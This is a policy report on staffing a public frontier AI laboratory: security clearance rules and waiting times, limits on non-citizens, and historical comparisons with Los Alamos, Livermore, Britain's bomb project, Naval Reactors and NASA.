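To apply for a clearance, a person first needs a job offer and sponsorship from an agency or a contractor with classified work. The recruit fills in a long form about past addresses, jobs, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. Investigators then check criminal and financial records and interview relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test and a psychological examination. Officials weigh the findings and decide whether to grant the clearance, a step called adjudication. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office.

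Classified information has three levels: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Access to the most sensitive intelligence requires a Top Secret clearance and a further approval. The Department of Energy has its own clearances for nuclear secrets: L, which requires the same level of investigation as Secret, and Q, which requires the same level as Top Secret. At every level, people may see only what they need for their work.

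### Which jobs would need one

The existing AI companies train frontier models without requiring their researchers to hold clearances, so clearances aren't necessary for the technical work itself. Collecting web pages, testing designs on small models, keeping a cluster running and teaching a model to write programs can all be unclassified. Argonne's researchers trained their weather model, AERIS, as open science.

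Other jobs do need a clearance. Evaluators who compare a model's answers with real weapons designs have to know the designs, which at an Energy Department lab would usually require a Q clearance. Engineers who install a model on a classified network need access to that network. If the lab trained a model on intelligence reports, the model might reproduce them, so everyone who handled that version would need a clearance too.

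It is less clear whether the main training run would require clearances. The government could classify the parameters and training methods because of what the finished model can do, even if all the data were public. Nearly everyone in pre-training and reinforcement learning would then need a clearance. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, recommends clearing everyone who works on a national project. It argues that guarding the parameters is not enough, because one expert can give another a secret worth billions of dollars in a ten-minute conversation.

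### How long it takes

The government publishes several versions of its clearance times every quarter. The Performance Accountability Council oversees federal vetting, and its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for April to June gives an average of 82 days for a Top Secret investigation, not counting the steps before and after it. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reports that the whole Top Secret process takes an average of 243 days for contractors' employees: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate. It reports 197 days for Secret clearances. The U.S. Intelligence Community's recruitment page, *Security Clearance Process*, gives an average of 9 to 12 months.

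| Time for Top Secret or equivalent | Steps covered | Cases covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 days | Investigation only | Fastest 90% | Performance Accountability Council |
| 82 days | Investigation only | All | Performance Accountability Council |
| 148 days | Whole process | Fastest 90%, January to March 2026 | Performance Accountability Council |
| 243 days | Whole process | All contractor cases | ClearanceJobs |
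| 9–12 months | Whole process, with any polygraph | Intelligence agencies | U.S. Intelligence Community |

Leaving out the slowest tenth of cases makes the average wait look much shorter. If nine people wait 60 days and one waits 400, the average is 60 days for the fastest 90% but 94 for all ten. Congress established the "fastest 90%" measure in 2004, and the council began to replace it only in mid-2026. A lab should plan with the average for all cases, especially since researchers who have lived in several countries are likely to be among the slow ones.

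Even figures on the same basis can differ. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March stated that Top Secret investigations were down to 57 days for the fastest 90%. Three months later, the council gave 90 days for the same quarter and measure. The first figure is for the end of the quarter, and the second is presumably an average over the whole quarter.

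Older figures are less reliable. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from mid-2024 and found that 63% were inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 about timing, 36 were wrong, mostly because of one error by the Pentagon's investigation agency. It should have dropped the slowest 10% of cases and averaged the rest, but it also dropped the slowest 10% within each step, so the times it reported from 2020 to 2024 were too short. It has since corrected the method. The official times also left out up to 15 days that applicants spent completing and correcting their forms.

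Clearances have become faster recently. For the fastest 90% of cases, the whole process for the highest tier fell from 220 days in the summer of 2025 to 148 in early 2026. Top Secret times had grown longer for several years before that, Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of the GAO in *Personnel Vetting*. The improvement may not last, because the number of pending cases rose again in the spring, to more than 152,000 from 98,000 in January (Performance Accountability Council, *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*, 2026).

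The investigation agency hopes AI will speed up background checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official describes using AI for very small decisions that then go to a human. The average Top Secret investigation still took 82 days that quarter, and the average Secret investigation took 57, so the "hours" in the title can apply only to some checks or cases.

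### Citizens, non-citizens and the foreign-born

Only US citizens are eligible for a clearance. Naturalised citizens can apply wherever they were born, including India or China. Permanent residents must first become citizens, and they usually have to wait five years before applying for citizenship.

As a narrow exception, an agency that badly needs a non-citizen's expertise can allow that person to see particular classified information. For contractors' staff, this is called a Limited Access Authorization. It covers only information that the United States could release to the person's own country, and excludes Top Secret material and nuclear weapons data. It might be useful for a British or Canadian researcher, but hardly ever for a Chinese one.

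Most figures about AI researchers count immigrants, including those who have become citizens. A senior researcher at a leading American lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born and that many employees were Chinese nationals. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that all 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants, seven of them from China. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, roughly 70% of Silicon Valley's college-educated technology workers are foreign-born.

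Figures for non-citizens are much harder to find, and the incumbents do not seem to publish any. Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that 4.3% of the American AI workforce holds an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The share of non-citizens must be higher, because the estimate leaves out permanent residents and people on other visas. It also covers the whole field, not just the frontier labs. Business Today's *Why AI firms like Anthropic, OpenAI are filing for more H-1B visas* (2026) reports that Anthropic's certified H-1B applications rose from 10 to 59 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, and OpenAI's from 20 to 63. Those numbers are small compared with the companies' total staff, but non-citizens probably make up a far larger share of research teams than of the companies as a whole. Lawfare notes that non-citizens earn most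 American doctorates in AI-related fields.

### Relatives abroad and past drug use

Citizens with close family abroad can get clearances, but officials consider whether a foreign government could pressure them through those relatives. Harris and Harris interviewed intelligence professionals who said that Chinese authorities might begin by limiting a relative's healthcare or career and could go as far as imprisonment. They said some US citizens of Chinese origin face this pressure, as well as Chinese nationals. A lab that turned away everyone with family in China would lose many excellent researchers. If it considered each case properly, some of these researchers would wait much longer than average for a clearance.

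Applicants who used drugs years ago may well get a clearance, but their cases are less predictable. In a report on bringing AI experts into government during a crisis, the Institute for Law & AI found that agencies apply the same general guidelines very differently. Some tolerate almost no past use, while others may disregard it after several years. Agencies can make exceptions for people they badly need, but have no consistent rules for doing so. The institute thinks these standards could put off recruits from Silicon Valley in particular.

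Some candidates will not try to get a clearance. The Performance Accountability Council acknowledges that many qualified people have given up on government jobs because of the vetting. A researcher with offers from several AI companies has less reason than most to tolerate it.

### What would happen to 300 recruits?

Suppose a contractor-run lab chose 300 people who all applied for Top Secret clearances on the same day, and officials eventually approved every citizen. Roughly 46% of those citizens would have a clearance after six months and 83% after a year. This estimate needs more than the 243-day average, which a few very slow cases raise, so it also uses the spread in investigation times, which average 67 days for the fastest 90% and 82 days for all of them. It assumes that times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow cases, and that the whole process varies as much as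 the investigation does.

The share of non-citizens is also unknown. The table's first case, 4.3%, counts only H-1B visa holders and is almost certainly too low. If none of the lab's immigrants had become citizens, the senior researcher's estimate would imply a share of at least 50%, which is the table's 50% case. The 30% case is a guess between the two. Figures in the last two columns are rounded to the nearest five.

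| Non-citizens | Citizens among the 300 | Cleared after 6 months | Cleared after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 287 | 130 | 240 |
| 30% | 210 | 95 | 175 |
| 50% | 150 | 70 | 125 |

In the 30% case, 35 citizens would still be waiting for clearances after a year, but 90 non-citizens would be ineligible however long they waited. Citizenship would therefore be a bigger obstacle than delay for a lab intended to last. The 175 people with clearances would still outnumber the 150 or so researchers and engineers credited on DeepSeek's V3, but they might lack essential skills. If the ten people who knew how to lead a large reinforcement-learning run were all Chinese citizens, the lab would have nobody to direct that part of the work.

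### Ways to start sooner

An interim clearance lets someone start work before the investigation ends if the first checks find no problem. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that this could save several months, but that some agencies restrict interim holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. An interim holder might also see secrets and then fail the full investigation. People with complicated foreign ties are the least likely to pass the first checks.

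An agency can also let people start work on a preliminary decision, without giving them classified material. About 80% of workers who undergo vetting start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council, although only about half of agencies supplied data. For the most sensitive jobs, the preliminary decision took an average of 24 days in the spring of 2026. A lab with plenty of unclassified work could therefore have most recruits working within weeks.

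The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve of AI experts who get their clearances in advance and keep their ordinary jobs until a crisis. A first Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 300 people would cost about $1.5 million, less than 1% of their annual pay at the contractor ceiling. GAO notes that agencies must generally accept one another's vetting decisions, so reservists could in principle move quickly to a new lab, but experts told the institute that a transfer may take weeks or months. Since reservists would keep their other jobs, a permanent lab would do better to clear its own recruits while builders finish its data centre.

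The lab could avoid most of the problem by keeping its research unclassified and clearing only a small core of staff. Researchers without clearances could train the general model, and the core could adapt it for secret uses on a separate network. At the rate in the example, the lab would need nearly 90 citizens to apply to have a core of 40 ready within six months. A contractor could employ non-citizens for the unclassified work, whereas federal agencies mostly have to hire citizens.

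This arrangement has drawbacks. The cleared core would need enough skill to fix the classified version without showing it to the people who built the original. Researchers on the unclassified side might never learn why their model had failed at a secret task. Most seriously, a foreign spy could target people who know the training methods but have not been fully vetted. The lab could still run its own background checks, divide up access to the code and guard the model's parameters. But a small cleared core will not be enough if the government considers the methods themselves too dangerous to leave unclassified.

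Harris and Harris recommend expanding limited access for non-citizens and creating a separate clearance process that is faster and searches more widely than the present one. There is a precedent for admitting allied nationals, since émigré scientists worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War. Expanding limited access would bring in British and Canadian researchers with little difficulty, provided the United States was willing to share the lab's secrets with their governments. But under the present limits on such access, they could not do Top Secret work, and the change would not help with Chinese researchers, who may be the largest group of non-citizens.

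### Would an incumbent as operator escape the problem?

Anthropic or OpenAI could not simply move its research team into a classified government laboratory, because the citizenship rule and the standards for foreign ties and drug use apply to contractors' employees as well as to civil servants. Contractors may also wait longer for clearances. The government-wide average is 148 days without the slowest cases. If including them raises that average by the same proportion as it raises the average for investigations, the figure for all cases is about 180 days, compared with 243 for contractors. This comparison is rough because the periods and groups don't match exactly.

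An existing AI company would have some advantages. Its products already run on classified systems, so it must have some employees with clearances. It could also keep recruits on commercial work, at full pay, while they waited for theirs. With thousands of staff, it could send only citizens to the government site. But that would split up the experienced team the government would be hiring the company for, and any citizen the company could send would be equally eligible for a clearance if a public lab hired them directly.

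The operator also needs approval to hold classified information, which officials grant only after reviewing any foreign ownership. The universities and contractors that run the nuclear weapons laboratories have already gone through this process. They have security offices and thousands of employees with Q clearances, so they could start classified work sooner than most AI companies.

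## Where did the nuclear weapons laboratories find their people?

Two bomb laboratories that governments had to staff by the early 1950s, at Livermore in California and in Britain, may be better guides for a public AI lab than the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that supporters of such a lab often cite. Each had an established laboratory to catch up with, whereas nobody had designed a working atomic bomb when the Manhattan Project opened its laboratory at Los Alamos in 1943.

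### The scientists at Los Alamos

J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, took charge of research on the bomb's design in June 1942, when universities were doing the work under small, scattered contracts. By October the government had decided to bring the work together at one site. The official account, *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), lists eighteen places where the site's first scientists had been working. Eleven were universities or war laboratories on their campuses. Only one, Westinghouse, was a company, and the physicist who came from it, Edward Condon, left in May 1943.

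Oppenheimer spent the first three months of 1943 crossing the country to recruit, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. Most of the people he wanted already had other war work. James Conant, who chaired the government's defence research committee, helped persuade some of their employers to let them go. Several groups moved together and brought their equipment, which let work begin much sooner than if the machines had been ordered new. A team from Princeton went to Harvard to learn to run its cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, then took it apart and shipped it to New Mexico. Many of the recruits already knew how to work with one another, so Oppenheimer avoided one of the problems that jhallard saw at Meta.

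The scientists set conditions too. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, planned with Conant to make the research staff army officers in 1944. The physicist Robert Bacher agreed to come but promised to resign as soon as that happened, and the plan was never carried out. The scientists also refused to work under rules that let each person know only one part of the problem. They accepted isolation and, later, censored mail, and in return anyone with a scientific degree or similar training could attend a weekly talk about the whole laboratory's work.

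Many of the senior people were immigrants from Europe, including Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division. Alan Carr, senior historian at Los Alamos National Laboratory, thinks the work would have suffered without such a varied staff. Some of these immigrants could not get a clearance under today's rules. Emilio Segrè, an Italian physicist, led a research group at Los Alamos from 1943 but did not become an American citizen until 1944. His group's measurements showed that the simpler of the two bomb designs would not work with plutonium. The laboratory found formal clearance slow, and from September 1943 it let members vouch for one another's loyalty where necessary.

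British scientists began arriving at Los Alamos in December 1943. Hawkins and colleagues count seven experimental physicists, five theorists, five specialists in explosives and two in electronics. They joined American groups instead of forming their own. The laboratory had plenty of nuclear physicists but few people who understood how fluids and shock waves behave, and Sir Geoffrey Taylor, a visiting British consultant, helped to fill that gap. The British mission, which included the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, made up less than 1% of the eventual staff, but it supplied specialists whom the Americans lacked.

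### Drafted technicians and reluctant machinists

The original plan for Los Alamos was for about a hundred scientists, and somewhat more people in total with administrators, technicians and workshop staff. By May 1945 the laboratory had 2,231 people, more than half of them in engineering divisions and workshops. Oppenheimer had expected to finish most of the physics before starting on the engineering, but changed his mind in the first months. A government that planned an AI lab with 300 technical staff might also underestimate how many people it needed besides researchers.

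The scientists were young, averaging 29.4 years old in May 1945, so the army could draft many of the men. By 1943 junior scientists were almost the only trained people still available, according to the Department of Energy's *The Army and the Origins of the Nuclear Security Enterprise*. The army created the Special Engineer Detachment so that drafted men with technical skills could work on the bomb instead of going into combat. In May 1945 the detachment supplied 1,055 of the 2,231 staff at Los Alamos, or 47%. Only 29% of its members had degrees, and technicians outnumbered scientists. About 1,200 more served at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, according to the Y-12 plant there, which made uranium for the bomb.

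Some of these recruits had to invent the methods their jobs required. Edward Wilder, a naval officer, describes the laboratory's explosives site in a memoir printed with Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History Nonscientific Aspects of Los Alamos Project Y* (1973). He was assigned to develop ways of machining high explosives, which he was told nobody had done before. The first buildings had no machine shop, so workers shaped the castings with saws, rasps and planes. Wilder remembers a man kneeling on a block of explosive, sawing it with one hand and directing a stream of water onto the saw with the other. Almost all the staff at the site were military, and they believed this was because the work was too dangerous for civilians.

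Wilder had come from a less successful attempt to assign people by order. According to a rumour at Oak Ridge, one contractor had blamed late production on a shortage of technical staff, so the navy sent it the next 150 officer candidates with engineering degrees. Some were very unhappy because they had joined to fight, not to work in a factory, and a few had friends in Washington. The navy disbanded the unit in March 1944, and about 15 of the men went to Los Alamos.

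Civilian machinists were free to leave, and many did. The laboratory recruited 219 men in a drive in November and December 1944. The army housed the machinists in dormitories without their families and paid them an extra $100 a month to compensate. By January a third of the recruits had left, well over half of them citing living conditions. Few scientists resigned during the war, but the machinists, Hawkins and colleagues explain, saw Los Alamos as one of many possible war jobs. This evidence supports both sides of Lockwood's argument with Sitaraman and Pascal, because a mission kept the scientists, who knew what they were building and why, but was not enough to keep people less central to the project.

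### What the contractors contributed

The University of California became the laboratory's operator in January 1943, under what *Los Alamos*, another history, describes as a non-profit contract, and ran it until 2006. Oppenheimer and some of his closest colleagues came from its Berkeley campus, but most of the scientists did not come from the university, and it was Oppenheimer who persuaded people to join. The university mainly handled payroll and purchasing. Its purchasing offices in Los Angeles, New York and Chicago employed about 300 people at their peak, and staff in Los Angeles were not allowed to know what the laboratory did. Hawkins and colleagues call the university "remote from the concrete problems of Laboratory administration". Getting a salary policy approved took a year, partly because the government's contracting officer was also in Los Angeles.

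The factories that made uranium and plutonium for the bombs were different, because their operators brought industrial staff and knew how to run a very large plant. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of the camera company Eastman Kodak, ran the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge. The plant used machines called calutrons to separate out the rare kind of uranium that a bomb needs, by bending beams of uranium in a magnetic field. At Berkeley, where physicists had developed the method, only people with doctorates ran the machines, according to Y-12. Kenneth Nichols, the army officer who supervised construction, worried that he might need "hundreds or even thousands of PhDs", according to the American Nuclear Society's *General Kenneth Nichols and the Manhattan Project*.

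Tennessee Eastman instead trained young women, many of them straight out of high school. They sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep the output as high as possible, without knowing what they were making. Herbert York, a physicist who worked at the plant, estimated in an interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project that there were 6,000 of them. He rounded up from 5,600, based on about 1,400 panels that each needed roughly four people to cover three shifts, weekends and holidays. The National Park Service puts the plant's whole workforce at 22,000.

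The Department of Energy describes a contest in which Y-12's operators, who were young women, outperformed a group of scientists. When something went wrong, the scientists kept adjusting the dials to find the cause, while the operators told a supervisor. The story may have been embellished over the years, but the plant's output is better evidence of the operators' ability. All the highly enriched uranium that reached Los Alamos before the first bomb test had passed through Y-12's final stage.

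The women could take over because physicists and engineers had already reduced the job to a panel, some rules and a supervisor to call. Some work at an AI lab could be simplified in the same way. A technician can watch a training run overnight and restart it on spare chips if the engineers have written a good procedure. But the operators did not design the calutrons, and nobody has reduced choosing a model's design to a procedure.

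Tennessee Eastman's expertise was industrial, and secrecy kept even its president from learning much about the bomb. York recalls him suggesting that Y-12 process the material from Hanford, in Washington State, apparently because he thought Hanford was another uranium plant. Hanford made plutonium, a different element, but York had to talk him out of the idea without saying why.

DuPont, a chemical company, designed, built and ran Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Its engineers had never built a nuclear reactor, and physicists at the University of Chicago had to teach them the science. But the engineers knew that large plants seldom work exactly as planned, so they gave the first reactor about a third more fuel channels than the physicists thought it needed. When the reactor shut down soon after starting in September 1944, because a by-product was absorbing neutrons, the operators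 could load uranium into the extra channels and keep it running. A government AI lab might want a contractor with similar engineering experience for its data centre and power supply, and many companies that build these are not AI developers.

### Livermore's novices

For several years after the war, Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. The first Soviet test, in 1949, led the physicist Edward Teller to campaign for a second laboratory to work on the hydrogen bomb. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the University of California's Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, could offer a disused naval air station at Livermore and a group of young physicists who had already worked on one bomb test.

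*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993) describes how they got that experience. In February 1950 York, who had finished his doctorate the year before, flew to Los Alamos with a colleague to ask how Berkeley could help. After a week and a half of talks, they promised to measure the temperature inside an experimental explosion in the Pacific. Fifty-four people from the Radiation Laboratory worked on the experiment, which succeeded in May 1951. Oppenheimer and Gordon Dean, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had opposed a second laboratory, but they later testified that the availability of these young physicists had helped to change their minds.

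York, aged 30, was in charge when Livermore opened in September 1952. It had 123 staff, about 50 of whom were still at Berkeley, and a first-year budget of $600,000. Lawrence believed that bright young people with reasonable support would find their way without famous leaders or detailed goals.

Livermore's scientists had measured another laboratory's explosion, but that had not taught them how to design a bomb. Their first two, tested in Nevada in 1953, released much less energy than they had predicted. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, is said to have asked where the new ideas were. Livermore's hydrogen bomb test in 1954 was also a disappointment. The laboratory had to use a Los Alamos fission device to start the reaction because it had no proven one of its own, according to Physics and History's *Koon* (2020).

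The Atomic Energy Commission nevertheless kept funding the laboratory. While the tests were still failing, the staff grew to well over a thousand and the annual budget reached $14 million. Livermore's fission designs began to work in 1955, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998) in the laboratory's own magazine, Science & Technology Review. Its hydrogen bombs followed in 1956, and the next year the navy chose Livermore to design the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. By the end of the 1960s, most of the country's strategic warheads were Livermore designs.

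This is good evidence that a public laboratory with a mostly inexperienced staff can catch up with an established one and even overtake it. But Livermore had a lot of help. Teller had worked on bombs at Los Alamos during the war, and the new laboratory had access to the older one's secret reports. Anthropic probably wouldn't give a public competitor similar access. Livermore also had a sponsor that tolerated three failures in a row. At the price Anthropic seems to pay for chips, three failed training runs could cost an AI lab nearly $2 billion before it had a model to show Congress.

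The University of California operated both Los Alamos and Livermore, but Livermore's first bombs failed. Most of the university's employees who knew how to design a bomb were still at Los Alamos.

### Britain's former colleagues

Britain is the closest case to a public AI lab that recruits former employees of an existing AI company. In August 1946 the United States passed the McMahon Act, which barred it from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Britain had merged much of its bomb research into the American project and now had to work without American data. In January 1947 the British government decided to build a bomb anyway.

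William Penney, a mathematician who had worked at Los Alamos on the effects of explosions, led the British bomb project. Only a few of his staff had been there. Fuchs, by then head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, advised them until his arrest as a spy in 1950. Nearly everyone else had to learn from this small group, from the papers they had, and by experiment. They based their design on the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki, and their first test succeeded off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

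The British government had sent Penney's veterans and could bring them home, so they had never strictly been American employees. But like someone who leaves OpenAI, they had learned the work inside the leading laboratory and could no longer ask it for help. They also knew only the parts they had worked on. Hawkins and colleagues count nineteen specialists, none of them a chemist or metallurgist, and few British scientists had been allowed into the Hanford plutonium plant. Britain had to develop much of its plutonium production and metalworking itself. A public lab that hired a few people from an existing company's reinforcement-learning team would have similar gaps in pre-training, unless it chose its recruits to cover every step.

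The table compares the three laboratories.

| Laboratory | Relevant experience at the start | First successful bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Nuclear physics, but no bomb design | July 1945, 28 months after Oppenheimer arrived |
| Britain | A handful of people who had worked at Los Alamos | October 1952, five years and nine months after the decision |
| Livermore | One successful measurement at a bomb test, and a few people from Los Alamos | 1955, about two and a half years after opening |

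Britain took longest even though it had veterans and a design to copy, but Penney's team had to wait for plutonium as well as learn how to use it. Britain's first plutonium-producing reactor started in October 1950 and delivered its first plutonium early in 1952, so the longer timeline doesn't show that the designers learned slowly. A new AI lab would face a similar wait if its staff were ready before its data centre.

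Even then, Britain had only caught up to where the United States was in 1945. Four weeks after the British test, the United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen bomb. Former employees can tell a new laboratory what the leader was doing when they left. That is useful if the goal is to have any bomb, but much less useful in AI, where a model that was the best available two years ago may be of little use to the government now.

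### Why AI would be harder to staff

In 1942 no company knew how to design an atomic bomb. Scientists had published the discovery of fission before the war, and any good nuclear physicist could understand the theory. In April 1943 Robert Serber, one of Oppenheimer's colleagues, gave the new arrivals at Los Alamos a short course on everything known about the bomb. He estimated that it would need about 15 kilograms of uranium or 5 of plutonium inside a heavy casing, and both figures were roughly right.

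Oppenheimer recruited from the universities because the physicists were there. A government that followed his example in AI would recruit mainly from the companies, and would have to persuade people to resign. His success is therefore good evidence that a government lab wouldn't need an operating contract with an existing AI company, but it offers little support for the much stricter rule of hiring no former employees of those companies.

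The weapons laboratories also faced less competition for staff than a government AI lab would. For decades, anyone who wanted to design nuclear weapons had to work for a government or its contractor. A physicist who disliked Los Alamos could go back to a university, but no company would pay five times as much for the same job. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals, but neither risked losing its whole staff to a private company.

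The war also kept pay down. Los Alamos paid many scientists the same monthly rate they had earned before, on a principle of "no loss no gain". A professor who had earned $4,000 for a ten-month academic year would get $4,800 for twelve months, or roughly $90,000 in today's money. At first the laboratory could hardly raise anyone above that level, because the rules virtually froze salaries over $400 a month. Scientists from industry kept their higher pay, which caused resentment. But nobody had to give up a million dollars a year to join. For many of the younger men the main alternative was the army, and the army had sent nearly half the staff to the laboratory as members of its Special Engineer Detachment.

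Much of this advantage disappeared after the war. Many scientists returned to their universities after 1945, and the resulting staff shortage helped delay work on the hydrogen bomb, as Fitzpatrick explains in *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*. A public AI lab founded in an emergency could lose people the same way once the emergency passed. Livermore's record is more encouraging. By 1958, long after the wartime project had ended, it had 3,000 employees and had trained many of its own designers, with steady public money and no private employer trying to hire them.

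## How have public agencies trained specialists in peacetime?

Unlike Livermore, three other American Cold War programmes had to compete with companies or universities for many of the experts they needed. The navy needed engineers who could build a reactor small enough for a submarine, NASA needed spacecraft designers, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes, needed leading mathematicians. None of these agencies could order experts to join.

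### Rickover's school for reactor engineers

In 1946 the navy sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few younger officers to Oak Ridge to find out whether a nuclear reactor could power a ship. Most people who knew anything about nuclear power still worked at Manhattan Project sites like Oak Ridge, according to *75 years of science and technology*, a history from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Rickover left convinced that a reactor could power a ship, but the country did not have the hundreds of engineers he would need.

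Rickover's project got its own office in the navy's Bureau of Ships in 1948. The office, later known as Naval Reactors, also became part of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work. At first Rickover could bring back only some of the officers who had been with him at Oak Ridge. *Nuclear Navy*, the official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), describes how he trained the rest. Three new officers with graduate degrees in ship engineering taught themselves through textbooks, written assignments and visits to laboratories. The plan called for 854 hours of study at 16 hours a week, or about a year on top of their jobs. In June 1949 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began an advanced nuclear course for naval officers.

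The Oak Ridge School of Reactor Technology followed in March 1950, with a one-year course for 20 students. Rickover picked most of them himself, including engineers who had worked for him during the war or whom he had met at navy suppliers. Enrolment soon reached 120. Within six years the school had trained 34 people for Rickover's office, 22 for other navy offices and shipyards, and 60 for contractors. Just over half of these graduates worked for companies, so a government laboratory was teaching reactor engineering to industry. In AI, the government would be learning from the companies, because they have the experience.

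Two companies did most of the design work. Westinghouse ran the Bettis laboratory near Pittsburgh and General Electric ran the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York, both for the commission. Rickover's Washington office had no drawing boards or test equipment. His engineers questioned the contractors constantly, and could object to a design or suggest another. They were not supposed to give orders, because Rickover wanted the company to remain responsible for making the equipment work. Krahn, a former engineer in the office, writes in *Naval Reactors (NR)* that the government's staff had to be as good as the contractors' best people. Otherwise the office would have depended on the contractors' recommendations.

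Rickover wanted zirconium for the reactor core because the metal absorbs few neutrons. The only American company selling it in sufficiently pure form produced about 86 pounds in 1948. Rickover's staff surveyed everyone working on the metal, and in July 1950 he approved a plant at Bettis that could make 3,000 pounds a month. It was running about twelve weeks later. The first reactor, a full-size prototype in Idaho, started up in 1953, seven years after Rickover went to Oak Ridge. The submarine Nautilus put to sea in January 1955.

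Rickover had less success with General Electric. The company's president regarded him as one customer among many, and physicists at Knolls wanted to continue broader research. Their prototype, which used liquid sodium to carry heat, started about two years after Westinghouse's, and the navy abandoned the design after trying it in one submarine. Sodium reacts violently with water, so the design would have been difficult under any management. Still, even a very capable government staff could not make a company give the project the same priority that Rickover gave it.

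### How Naval Reactors replaced its first experts

From 1956 Rickover recruited mainly new graduates, because he thought many experienced engineers had picked up bad habits in large bureaucracies. He found them through the navy's reserve officer training programme at universities. Candidates had to be in the top tenth of their engineering or science courses, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Passing Rickover's Muster*, an account by a former deputy manager of the programme. Three senior staff interviewed each candidate separately, and then Rickover did.

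By 1980 the Washington headquarters of Naval Reactors had 359 people, including clerks and finance staff. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Duncan, 1990) describes how new engineers were trained at that time. They worked in the office for six months to a year, taking a ten-week course while there, and then spent six months at Bettis, where they had more than 560 hours of classes. They could therefore take up a regular assignment after 12 to 18 months. Recruits still take a five-month course at Bettis about a year after joining, according to *Shipyard hosts Naval Reactors employees during two-week orientation program for new engineers* (Maxfield, 2024).

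Rickover eventually refused to hire almost anyone with experience elsewhere. He could do this because he had already spent years building a staff who could teach. A new AI lab that adopted the same rule from the start would have nobody to teach its recruits.

The navy also trained people to operate the reactors at sea. Trainees took six months of classes and then worked for six months on a land-based prototype. Between January 1956 and the summer of 1959, almost 150 officers and more than a thousand enlisted men completed the classroom course. About 3% of officers and more than 10% of enlisted men dropped out or failed. Rickover insisted on real reactors instead of simulators because he thought people would not otherwise learn how careful they had to be. An AI school would likewise have to give its students time on a very expensive cluster.

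Acquisition Talk's *Rickover's take on professionalism in Navy R&D* (2021) quotes Rickover's 1959 testimony to Congress, in which he said that people often left the government for industry to do the same work at twice the pay. He thought they left mainly because of interference and a lack of opportunity. Nearly everyone on his own staff had better-paid offers, he said, but they stayed because "superior people are attracted only by challenge".

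That was a generous description of his own organisation. Hewlett and Duncan report that some civilian engineers made a career there but many stayed only a few years, so the office constantly needed replacements. Duncan writes that enough of the later recruits stayed after their four or five years of required service, though there was never a surplus. Rickover's experience supports Sitaraman and Pascal's belief that a mission can partly make up for lower pay. But he was competing with offers of about twice a government salary, whereas the Federation of American Scientists thinks AI companies often pay senior researchers at least five times the federal pay limit.

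Conscription also helped Naval Reactors recruit. The United States drafted young men for most of the period from 1948 to 1973, so a graduate who turned down Naval Reactors might have had to serve somewhere less interesting. A public AI lab could offer to pay for students' doctorates in return for several years of work, but it would not have the draft to make the offer more attractive.

### NASA started with thousands of experts

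NASA opened in October 1958 with about 8,000 staff from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had studied flight for the government since 1915. In 1960 it took over more than 4,000 people from the army's missile agency in Huntsville, Alabama. Their leader, Wernher von Braun, had designed rockets for Nazi Germany before coming to the United States with many of his colleagues. American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn* reports that in 1962 he looked back on three decades of continuous rocket work. NASA's early speed is therefore weak evidence that a government can create a skilled workforce quickly. The American government has never had an equivalent of NACA for frontier AI.

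NASA needed more people for the Space Task Group, the team in Virginia preparing to put an American into orbit. On 20 February 1959 the Canadian government cancelled the Avro Arrow, an advanced jet fighter, and thousands of people lost their jobs. Thirty-two of Avro's engineers accepted offers from NASA and reported for work on 9 April, according to Discover's *The Canadians Who Got America to the Moon*. CTV News' *Meet the Canadians who helped America win the race* reports that they made up a third of the Space Task Group, and Global News adds that about half of them were British. The American and Canadian governments took less than seven weeks to work out how foreign nationals could join an American government programme.

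CTV News quotes the writer Amy Shira Teitel saying that Robert Gilruth, who led the group, could not find any American engineers who wanted to come. Most of the group was not from Avro, so that can't be literally true, but it suggests that recruiting was difficult. Jim Chamberlin, the Arrow's chief of technical design, later managed Gemini, NASA's second series of crewed spacecraft. The Avro recruits did not need long training because they had already built something comparable.

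A government AI lab could have similar luck if a leading company failed, as Schneier and Sanders imagine, or closed a research division. The lab would have to make offers before the company's rivals did. Without such a failure or closure, there is no pool of unemployed frontier researchers to recruit from.

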